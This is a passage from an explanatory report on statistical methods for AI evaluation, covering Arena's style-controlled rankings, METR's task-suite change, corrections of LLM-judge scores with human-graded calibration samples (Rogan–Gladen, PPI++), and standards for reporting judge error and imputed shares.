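The z values are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, Arena divides the difference by the combined length, so 40 tokens (words or parts of words) against 20 counts as 0.33, and 520 against 500 as only 0.02. It then puts the values on a common scale. The regression estimates every β and γ from the votes. Arena ranks the models by β alone, which compares them as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

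Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and tone in April 2025 and published the coefficients.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.014 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |

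Length matters far more than anything else in the table. Suppose that Model A has an observed win rate of 60% in votes against Model B, and that A's answers are always one unit longer on the regression's scale. A's log-odds of winning are 0.41. Subtracting 0.24 for length leaves 0.17, which corresponds to an imputed win rate of 54%.

The tone labels are imputed too. Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned them, and Chen and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. An error in the labels would affect the adjustment even though people cast all the votes.

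These adjustments changed the rankings noticeably. In 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o. In 2025, controlling for tone and emoji as well as style lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7.

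Arena still uses this approach, according to its *FAQ*, but not everywhere. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard returned to the plain formula by default in August 2025, because style affected search answers differently from ordinary chat. This is the same problem as the unstable coefficient, where a value estimated in one market may be wrong in another. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* adds that the ranking code and a fraction of the data are public, so outsiders can test other choices of features.

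Omitted features are a problem here too. Each model has its own β, so the length coefficient is estimated by comparing votes on the same two models at different gaps in answer length. If showing its reasoning makes a model's answers both longer and better, the length coefficient will include some of that improvement in quality. Models that often show their reasoning will then rank too low. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they hope to run randomised trials. One possible trial would show voters short and long versions of answers with the same content.

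### Whether style should count

Hedonic adjustment and style control use similar regressions for opposite purposes. BLS removes the value of a plasma screen because buyers care about it, and counts the rest as the price change. Arena assumes that length should not count, so it removes the effect of length and treats the remainder as the model's strength. The votes can't be used to test that assumption, because voters who like a clear layout and voters fooled by padding both produce a positive coefficient.

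The unadjusted 60% is the right figure for the share of people who prefer Model A's answers, and adjusting it makes it worse. The adjusted 54% may be closer as a measure of content quality, because the 60% also reflects something irrelevant to quality.

Some corrections are easy to justify under either target. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. It found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a coefficient for each bias. Users gain nothing from an answer being on the left, so that effect can be removed without losing anything they want. Loading time is harder to classify, because users do care about waiting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing ranking that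 controls for it, along with length and formatting.

Arena now takes a more favourable view of style. In announcing its factuality ranking, Arena says that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do" and that the deeper worry is polished answers that hide errors. The new ranking tries to measure those errors directly. AI agents take factual claims from a sample of comparisons, check them against the web and estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. By default, these results carry 25% of the weight in the ranking and human votes carry the rest. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* shows that in July 2026 users had to switch this ranking on.

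As the weight on factuality increases, OpenAI's and xAI's models generally rise or stay level, while Anthropic's and Google's fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fall sharply.

This addresses the worry about hidden errors better than subtracting points for length does, because a long, accurate answer loses no points. But it adds models' verdicts to a ranking that had been based on people's votes. Arena adjusted the agents' probabilities using verified examples, but its announcement doesn't include an error rate for them. Averaging also lets a model offset a false claim by adding true but trivial ones.

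A price index for AI itself could also use hedonic adjustment, by regressing model prices on speed, benchmark scores and other features. BLS's list has no separate entry for AI services and shows no quality adjustment for computer software. Errors in the scores would cause errors in any such index. If each benchmark point added 5% to a model's price and a judge overrated a new model by 2.5 points, the index would understate that model's quality-adjusted price by about 11%.

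### Linking an old test to a new one

Replacing a test breaks the series of scores, just as changing a data source breaks a price series. Price statisticians usually fix this by calculating both series for an overlap period and multiplying the old one by the ratio of new to old. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 40, 50 and 60 on an old test, and the third scores 45 on a new one. The link factor is 45/60, or 0.75, so the old scores become 30, 37.5 and 45. This preserves the growth rates in the old series but assumes that the same ratio applies at every score level.

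METR's change of task suite in January 2026 shows how badly that assumption can fail. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which left only 102 of the new suite's 228 tasks unchanged. It re-estimated the time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, for 14 of the 33 models it had tested. Some of the others were no longer available, needed different software or had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR compares old and new estimates for these seven:

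| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The link factor would be 0.42 if METR took it from GPT-4 (1106) and 1.55 if it took it from GPT-5. These differ by a factor of 3.7, or about a year of progress at the long-run rate. Some of this difference is noise, because the intervals around individual horizons are wide. But the horizons of both early models fell and those of all five later models rose, so a single factor can't convert the old scale into the new one.

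For its long-run trend, METR joined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 directly to the new estimates for later models, without a link factor. The doubling time stayed at 196 days. Scaling the three old estimates by the ratio for GPT-4 (0314), the earliest model in the table, would add about 0.6 doublings to the roughly 12.6 since GPT-2. A rough calculation from the first model to the last then gives a doubling time of about 187 days, so the long-run trend is not very sensitive to how METR joins the two series.

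The recent trend is more sensitive to the change of suite. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, mainly because the GPT-4 estimates went down and the later ones went up. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher, though METR describes the change as 20% faster progress. The two trends also include slightly different models.

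METR thinks that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepts that this slightly changes the quantity it is estimating. Linking scores from the two suites cannot remove that change. To tell whether progress sped up, researchers should compare trends within one suite. If they join the two, they should say where the join is, as METR did on its chart. The same issue arises with the suite METR introduced in November.

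METR also changed the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate this effect from the change of tasks, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. The horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes for GPT-4o and rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but horizons fell by only about 6% on average. METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, and each model's horizon was nearly the same on both. This supports METR's view that the software explains a fairly small share of the changes.

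### Changing the collector or the judge

BLS had no such overlap when it moved price collection from shops to websites during the pandemic. Shop visits supplied 72% of prices in February 2020, 44% in March and none in April. BLS included any resulting price changes in the index. It could not separate the effect of the switch from the price change that collectors would have found in shops.

March prices give a rough idea of the size of the effect, because collectors used both methods that month. Food prices switched from shop visits to websites rose by an average of 2.1%, while those collected the same way in both months hardly changed. Clothing prices switched to websites fell by 5.8%, compared with a 1.8% rise for those collected in shops both times and a 1.4% fall for those collected online both times. The switch may therefore have raised measured food prices and lowered measured clothing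 prices. As with April's food prices, though, the groups contained different products, and prices collected later in March may have reflected the start of the pandemic as well as the new method.

When collectors returned to a shop, BLS compared the new price with the last one from before the pandemic. The website prices collected in between then had no effect on the total change, just as a temporary imputed price has none. But by July 2023 visits supplied only 47% of prices, which means that many items had not returned to in-person collection.

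An evaluator who changes judges can measure the effect of the change directly by grading the same existing answers with both judges, since the models and questions stay the same. This requires access to the old judge, which Anthropic no longer had for DRACO.

Changing the judge and the formula at the same time makes it harder to tell how much each change affected the scores. On 12 October 2026, Arena replaced the rules it used to detect agents' failed computer commands with an AI judge. It also changed the score from the number of turns an agent took to recover to the number of failures per command. Many models' scores shifted. Arena promised to recalculate past scores, which will make the series consistent and is better than linking the old scores to the new ones. To show how much of each shift came from the judge, Arena would also have to publish scores that combine the new judge with the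 old formula.

If recalculation is impossible, a single link factor is usually the wrong way to join scores from two judges. The judge in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. If a new judge has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.95, an evaluator who links their scores using a model with a true accuracy of 50% gets a factor of 50/57.5, or 0.87.

| True accuracy | Old judge | New judge | Old score × 0.87 |
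|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35.0% | 23.0% | 30.4% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 86.0% | 76.1% |

The linked score is about 7 points too high for the weak model and 10 points too low for the strong one. Each judge's expected score is a straight-line function of true accuracy, so the relation between the two judges' scores is also a straight line:

new score = 1.2 × old score − 19 points

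Two overlap models of different ability are enough to find this line, apart from sampling error. If a third model's scores fall well off the line, at least one judge probably has different error rates for different models, and no single formula will convert the old scores reliably.

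## Correcting model-made grades with a small human-graded sample

A judge's expected score is a straight-line function of true accuracy, so an evaluator who knows the line can work back from the score to the accuracy. To find the line, the evaluator needs a calibration sample, a set of answers that both the judge and human experts have graded. Evaluators mainly use such a sample in two ways.

### Inverting the judge's error rates

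Rogan and Gladen published the older method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the formula for judge error for the true accuracy, θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the judge's score, q₁ is its sensitivity, q₀ is its specificity, and the denominator is Youden's J. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 gives a score of 72.5%, the corrected estimate is (0.725 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, or 70%.

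In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the error rates. Suppose the judge alone grades 1,000 answers and passes 725. Experts and the judge both grade another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same model's answers to the same test.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 126 | 6 | 132 |
| Experts reject | 14 | 54 | 68 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The estimated sensitivity is 126/132, or 0.955, and the estimated specificity is 54/68, or 0.794. The corrected score is 69.3%.

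A confidence interval for this figure has to include the error from both samples. Apart from small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues use this variance:

[p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)²q₀(1−q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1−q₁)/m₁] / J²

The first term comes from the n answers that only the judge graded. The other two come from the calibration sample, which has m₀ wrong answers and m₁ correct ones. In the example, the 95% interval extends 6.3 points either way. If the judge graded a million answers instead of 1,000, the first term would be almost zero, but the interval would still extend 5.1 points either way.

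Lee and colleagues also derive how to divide the experts' effort between wrong and correct answers. The interval is shortest when m₀/m₁ is about (1/p − 1)√κ, where κ is (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁), and a pilot sample of perhaps ten answers of each kind gives a first estimate of κ. For the judge above, the rule gives about 86 wrong answers and 114 correct ones, which narrows the interval only from 6.3 points to 6.2. The rule helps more when the alternative is an equal split. If the model's true accuracy were 10%, the rule would cut the margin from 10.1 points to 8.2, but a plain random sample would do just as well, at 8.0. Experts also have to grade an answer before anyone knows whether it is correct, so the rule is easiest to use with answers they have already graded.

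Correction works poorly for rare behaviour. In the earlier safety example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flagged 3.9% of replies as harmful when the true rate was 1%. The formula recovers the 1% if the evaluator knows the specificity exactly. If experts measured the specificity on 300 harmless replies, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3.2% because of the uncertainty in that measurement alone.

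### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the second method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. It starts from the experts' average on the calibration sample and adds the difference between the judge's averages on the two samples:

0.66 + (0.725 − 0.70) = 0.685

The judge passed fewer of the calibration answers than of the others, which suggests that the calibration answers were slightly worse than usual, so the method raises the experts' 66% pass rate a little. Equivalently, the judge's pass rate on the calibration sample was 4 points too high, so the method subtracts 4 points from the judge's 72.5%.

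The improved version, PPI++, multiplies the difference by a weight, λ:

θ = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the calibration sample)

A λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a λ of 1 gives the original method. The best λ depends on how well the judge's verdict predicts the experts' verdict. Experts passed 90% of the calibration answers that the judge passed (126 of 140) and 10% of those it rejected (6 of 60), a difference of 0.80. PPI++ multiplies this difference by the share of all answers that only the judge graded (1,000/1,200), which gives a λ of 0.67 and an estimate of 67.7%.

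| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 1,000 grades alone | 72.5% | ±2.8 |
| Experts' 200 grades alone | 66.0% | ±6.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 69.3% | ±6.3 |
| PPI | 68.5% | ±5.2 |
| PPI++ | 67.7% | ±4.6 |

The margin of error from the judge's grades alone is the narrowest only because it doesn't account for the judge's errors. The Rogan–Gladen interval is barely narrower than the interval from the experts' grades alone, so a thousand judge grades added almost no precision.

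Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that for pass-or-fail grades no comparable method has a lower one than PPI++ with the best λ. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using two judges and the human votes on a random 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected interval missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits.

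Even the PPI++ intervals are too wide to separate closely matched models. Each calibration sample had 41 to 49 human votes, and a rough calculation suggests that an interval based on those votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, therefore do not seem to have reduced the number of human votes needed in this test.

Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the Rogan–Gladen correction. If a judge has equal sensitivity and specificity, it must be right at least 85.4% of the time before the correction can beat using the same number of human grades alone, even with unlimited judge grades. At 90%, the correction helps only if the evaluated model's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval,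 an easier task.

### What each method assumes

PPI requires the calibration answers to be a random sample of the answers under evaluation. Suppose the evaluator instead uses human-graded answers from an older model whose true accuracy is 50%. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 overrates that model by 7.5 points. PPI would subtract this from the new model's judge-assigned score of 72.5% and give 65%, although the true accuracy is 70%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 70%, because it uses only the judge's error rates, which are the same for both models in this example.

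Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. Their argument depends on the error rates staying the same when accuracy changes, and they acknowledge that a difference in answer length or style could break that assumption.

Both methods also require the evaluator not to use the calibration answers when developing the judge. If somebody adjusts the judge's prompt after reading where it disagreed with the human graders, the judge will match the human grades more closely on those answers than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

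### Sharing one calibration between two models

Evaluators have a strong incentive to reuse a judge's error rates, because if the rates are the same for every model, experts need to grade only one model's answers. Fiedler tested this approach on the MMLU-Pro answers described earlier, using the answer key in place of human graders. The test treated Qwen 2.5 as the established model with existing grades and Gemma 3 as a challenger with no budget for new ones.

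When two models share a calibration, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the difference between them is

(judge's score for A − judge's score for B) / J

A one-point error in the judge's difference becomes 1.3 points after correction when J is 0.75, and about 11 points when J is 0.09, as it was for Mistral Large grading Gemma 3's biology answers. Sampling error in the judge's scores grows by the same factor, so the variance it contributes grows as 1/J². The variance from uncertainty in J grows as 1/J⁴.

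The table shows the biology results with Mistral Large as the judge. A positive number means that Gemma 3 is ahead.

| Method | Gemma 3's lead, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen 2.5's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
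| PPI++, separate samples, twice as many grades | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The raw scores already ranked the two models in the wrong order, and sharing the calibration made the false gap more than two and a half times as large. The judge, Mistral Large, passed 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The shared correction uses a low rate of rejecting correct answers, so it counts almost all of Gemma 3's rejected answers as wrong. It estimates Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, when the true figure is 77%.

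Separate error rates remove this bias, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then covers more than 100 points. The PPI++ estimate has the right sign but overshoots. With J this low, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the calibration sample's average, and every estimate in the table uses the same random split of the questions, so an unlucky split may explain much of the overshoot.

PPI++ has the same problem if it uses one model's calibration sample to correct another model's scores. Suppose experts have graded only Model C's answers and the evaluator wants Model A's accuracy. The judge's scores for the two models differ by J times the true difference, so λ must be 1/J to recover that difference, which makes the estimate identical to Rogan–Gladen's. When each model has its own calibration sample, λ instead falls towards zero as J falls, so a worse judge has less influence on the estimate.

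One possible safeguard is to measure J for each model and share the calibration only if the values are close. The mathematics results passed this check, but the shared correction was still wrong. It put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, with intervals that excluded zero, although the two models were almost tied. Separate PPI++ estimates were within about a point of the truth. Fiedler treats similar values of J as necessary for sharing but not sufficient. Checking them also requires expert grades for each model, which reduces the saving from sharing.

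A judge can also get the difference between two models right when its scores for both are far off. On law questions, Mistral Large overrated both models by about 39 points. Because the two errors were nearly equal, Gemma 3 led by 2.5 points in the raw scores, close to its true lead of 2.6.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. One version lets those rates vary between kinds of output, which addresses the right problem, but experts would still have to grade enough outputs of each kind.

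### How many human grades a judge can save

The number of expert grades saved depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. Even with unlimited judge grades, each expert grade adds at most as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ²) expert grades used alone. In the worked example ρ² is 0.60, so the limit is 2.5, and the 200 expert grades can give at most the precision of about 500 used alone.

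Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that using a judge model can at most halve the number of true grades needed for a given precision when the judge agrees with the true grades at least 50% of the time, but at a rate no higher than the graded model's accuracy. The bound covers every unbiased estimator that uses only a random sample of true grades and the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts.

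Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a judge makes 100 mistakes grading them. If the judge wrongly passes 50 answers and wrongly rejects 50, it rejects 100 in total, and only half of those are really wrong. Its verdicts are then a weak guide to where the model failed, and each expert grade is worth at most 1.25 expert grades used without the judge. If all 100 mistakes are correct answers that the judge rejected, the judge still catches every failure, and the limit rises to 1.8.

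In experiments on the multiple-choice test MMLU and the chatbot test MT-Bench, the limit stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below 2 on MMLU. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts raised the limit a little, which put it slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B as well. Although these models are old, the theorem depends on the gap between the judge and the model rather than on their generation, and that gap is usually smallest for a new release.

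Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge that agrees with experts on 90% of answers is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points, because it can score one model 10 points too high and the other 10 points too low. For a two-point difference, it would have to agree more than 99% of the time. In an extreme case, the judge grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and every model under test is right whenever the judge is. The models can then differ only on questions the judge got wrong, where it marks correct answers as wrong, so each extra correct answer lowers a model's score and the ranking is exactly reversed.

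The bound does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Under a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can make the human-graded sample as informative as one up to four times its size. The gain may be far larger on CritPt, where the judge compares a formula with the answer key. Essays and medical advice have no such key, and expert grades cost the most for those tasks.

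*No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that PPI++ needs a minimum number of human grades before it beats using those grades alone, because it has to estimate λ from them. If the judge's grades are uncorrelated with the experts', PPI++ always does worse than the human grades alone. Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. At 0.4, each human grade combined with the judge's grades is worth about 1.5 human grades alone. Arawjo also suggests 30 or more human grades for each model or condition, and no fewer than 15. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses ρ² to calculate, before a study begins, how many human grades it will need.

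A correction can be worth making even when it saves little human grading. Arawjo used 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had found no significant difference between topics. A panel of six AI models rated the same essays, and its agreement with the raters, a weighted kappa of 0.66, would have looked respectable in a published paper. But a standard test on the panel's ratings found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The panel had overrated essays on being busy by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on distance learning by 0.06.

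After correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic, the p-value was 0.31. Arawjo redrew the 30 essays 300 times, and the corrected analysis produced a false finding in 3.7% of the draws, the same rate as the human ratings alone. In simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small systematic bias becomes statistically significant when a judge has little random noise.

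### Multiple imputation and missing information

Multiple imputation is a more general tool for filling in missing survey answers. Donald Rubin developed it because a single filled-in value looks as certain as a real one. A model judge's grade is a single imputation when it is treated as the true grade, and so is the rent that BLS assigns to a home whose occupants did not respond.

Applied to the worked example, the method has four steps:

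1. From the calibration sample, estimate how often experts pass answers that the judge passed (90%) and answers that it rejected (10%). Draw slightly different values at random, to reflect the uncertainty in both rates.
2. Give each of the other 1,000 answers a random expert grade with those chances.
3. Calculate the score from all 1,200 grades.
4. Repeat this M times and average the scores.

On average, 90% of the 725 passed answers and 10% of the 275 rejected ones count as correct. Adding the 132 that experts passed gives 812 out of 1,200, or 67.7%, which equals the PPI++ estimate. Chen and colleagues show that, for pass-or-fail grades, an estimator built on the same idea, which they call "impute-then-average", is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

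The uncertainty has two parts:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/M)B

W is the variance the score would have if all 1,200 grades were real, and B is the variance between the M scores. The fraction of missing information is roughly the share of the total variance that comes from B. In the example, W is 0.00018 and the total is 0.00056, so the fraction is 67%. The imputed share is 1,000 out of 1,200 grades, or 83%.

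The two measures differ because the imputed share counts the substituted grades, while the fraction of missing information depends on how well the judge predicts the real grades.

| Judge | Imputed share | Equivalent number of expert grades | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 83% | 1,200 | 0% |
| The judge in the example | 83% | 400 | 67% |
| No better than chance | 83% | 200 | 83% |

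The fraction of missing information is a better guide to precision, but it can mislead. If the judge graded 10,000 answers instead of 1,000, the fraction would rise to 95% even though the margin would shrink from 4.6 points to 4.2. This happens because the fraction is measured against the precision experts could have achieved by grading every answer, which also improves with more answers. The equivalent number of expert grades, which rises from 400 to about 480, is easier to interpret.

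The fraction of missing information also assumes that the calibration sample is representative. If experts had graded only short answers and the judge were more lenient on long ones, the corrected score would be too high, and the fraction would not reflect the error. The imputed share would at least show readers how many grades depended on that assumption.

### When the experts disagree

Every method above treats the experts' grade as the truth. If experts disagree, the evaluator has to decide whose opinion the score should represent. Suppose three experts grade 100 answers. All three pass 60 of them, exactly two pass another 20, only one passes another 10, and none passes the last 10.

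| Target quantity | True score |
|---|---|
| Share that a majority of the experts pass | 80% |
| Average share of experts who pass an answer | 76.7% |
| Share that all three experts pass | 60% |

A judge that reports 78% is slightly too strict by the first definition, slightly too lenient by the second and 18 points too lenient by the third. No statistical method can determine which definition to use. A hospital might reasonably want unanimity before it trusts medical advice, while a majority may be enough for an office memo. Lee and colleagues assume that graders agree or follow a fixed rule for settling disagreements, and suggest that otherwise the target may have to be a distribution of human judgments.

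Careless human grading is a different problem, and it can make the corrected score less accurate than the original. Suppose the target is the majority view of a large panel, the panel would pass 90% of a model's answers, and the judge always agrees with the panel. The evaluator calibrates the judge against one hurried grader who departs from the panel on a random 10% of answers. That grader passes only 82% of the answers, and the judge correctly passed half of those the grader rejects, so the judge's specificity appears to be 50%. Both Rogan–Gladen and PPI would lower the score from the correct 90% to 82%. Using the majority vote of three such graders would bring the result to about 88% if their mistakes were independent.

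Dorner and colleagues note that their bound applies to any cheap grader, including poorly instructed crowdworkers, whose labels are then worth little compared with an expert's. Arawjo thinks mixing human and AI grading is worthwhile only if the humans substantially agree with one another.

*Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as the evaluators agreed with each other. A model's grades could still be biased at that level of agreement, because its disagreements with people may all lean in the same direction, while disagreements among people may cancel out in the average.

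Experts are also hard to bring back. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions graded by people, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that new models can't feasibly be added once the original experts are unavailable. PPI has the same problem on a smaller scale because it needs new expert grades for every model. Replacement experts, like a new judge model, should regrade some of the old answers to show whether they are stricter than the original graders.

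Some evaluators use another model to supply the missing human grades. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code samples used to check the judge, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. A correction based on all 54 would treat the model's labels, 72% of the total, as observed expert grades. If that model and the judge shared a bias, their grades would agree and the correction would not remove the bias.

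## Reporting the imputed share of an AI score

Readers can correct a raw score, or check someone else's correction, only if the evaluator publishes the source of each part of the score and the judge's error rates. Several organisations have written guidance on what to publish, but most of it is voluntary, and it covers judges much better than it covers predicted or extrapolated results.

### What current standards ask for

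NIST released two relevant documents in early 2026. AI 800-2 is a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST urges evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions, which would help readers assess an extrapolated score. AI 800-3 is also non-binding. NIST's summaries of the two documents don't mention judges or imputed shares.

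The voluntary guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on AI 800-2 and covers judges in more detail. Under this guidance, besides comparing a judge's grades with human ones, evaluators should check the judge for bias and keep its logs with the scoring settings. The guidance focuses far more on what evaluators should do and keep than on what they should publish. It doesn't cover safeguard tests or tests of how a model tends to behave, where a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

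In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a voluntary standard for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological risk. Under the standard, evaluators should name the judge's underlying model, describe how the judge grades, and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of experts or another judge. Full credit normally also requires a measure of agreement, but evaluators who made no comparison can still get full credit by briefly explaining why.

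The measure of agreement can also be a rank correlation, which doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient. The standard's sample text reports a correlation of about 0.8 on 192 of 1,920 answers, which a reader couldn't use to correct a score. If the answers can be marked right or wrong, the same 192 expert grades would also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

McCaslin and colleagues also cover some other imputations. Evaluators should describe who wrote the answer key, although the wording assumes that people wrote it. Evaluators who tested only an earlier version of the released model must estimate the difference in capability to get full credit, using any method that seems reasonable to them. If a test mixes answer formats, they should report the proportion of each. Readers could often use those proportions to work out how much of the test a judge graded, so this is the closest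 thing in STREAM to an imputed share.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it is tied to a binding law, the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the code as a way for developers to show that they meet their obligations under the Act. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also do this in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

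The Network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Nobody can reproduce a judge-graded score without knowing the judge, so reproducibility arguably requires naming the judge, and internal validity arguably requires checking its errors. Neither requires reporting an imputed share. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also recognise that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art. If measuring a judge's errors becomes normal practice, signatories may find it hard to justify leaving it out.

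In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, launched Every Eval Ever, a shared data format with a public database. One record in the coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* shows that Arcadia Impact, an outside evaluator, ran Grok 2 on GAIA, a test of AI assistants, and got an accuracy of 3.8%. Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, plans to use the format to record rubric and judge versions. Evaluators could already enter a judge's error rates or an imputed share in the format's free-form fields.

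### Fiedler's checklist

Fiedler offers a checklist for scores that rest on a judge:

1. State the target quantity and whether the score is raw or corrected.
2. Treat scoring one model and comparing two models as separate problems.
3. Describe the calibration sample, including its size and whether the models share it.
4. Give confidence intervals and explain which sources of error they include.
5. Give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J, with intervals.
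6. When comparing models, give the difference in J, with an interval.
7. If these figures look bad, make a weaker claim.

The last item also rules out picking whichever correction gives the most favourable result when the judge is bad. Fiedler treats J and the difference in J between models as warning signs and sets no pass mark for either. In one set of simulations, the true gap between two models was five points and J was 0.3 for the first model. When J was 0.3 higher for the second model, a shared correction estimated the gap less accurately than the raw scores did.

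Detecting these warning signs takes a lot of human grading. Suppose experts grade 100 of a model's answers and find 80 correct and 20 wrong. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.80, J is 0.75, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.93 because only 20 answers were wrong. With 100 such grades for each of two models, the difference in J has a margin of error of about 0.26. The sixth item can therefore help identify a bad case, but it can't confirm a good one, as Fiedler's mathematics results showed.

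| Document | Binding? | Judge's identity | Judge's measured error | Imputed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's guidance | No | Keep on record | Validate on a sample | No |
| STREAM | No | Yes | Agreement, or a reason for not checking | No, only the mix of answer formats |
| EU code | Voluntary, linked to binding law | Arguably | Arguably | No |
| Every Eval Ever | No | Evaluators can record it | Evaluators can add it | Evaluators can add it |
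| Fiedler's checklist | No | Not listed | Yes, with intervals | No |

An imputed share would add little to Fiedler, because a judge grades every answer in the cases the checklist covers. The share becomes useful when a score combines several kinds of evidence.

### How much evaluators report now

Published results often lack even basic details. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 101,900 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For the median benchmark, they found only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Some of these gaps may have arisen when contributors copied scores from leaderboards and left out details that the original evaluator had published.

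For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can rarely compare two evaluators' figures. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Differences in grading could explain part of that, but nobody can tell how much without the evaluation settings.

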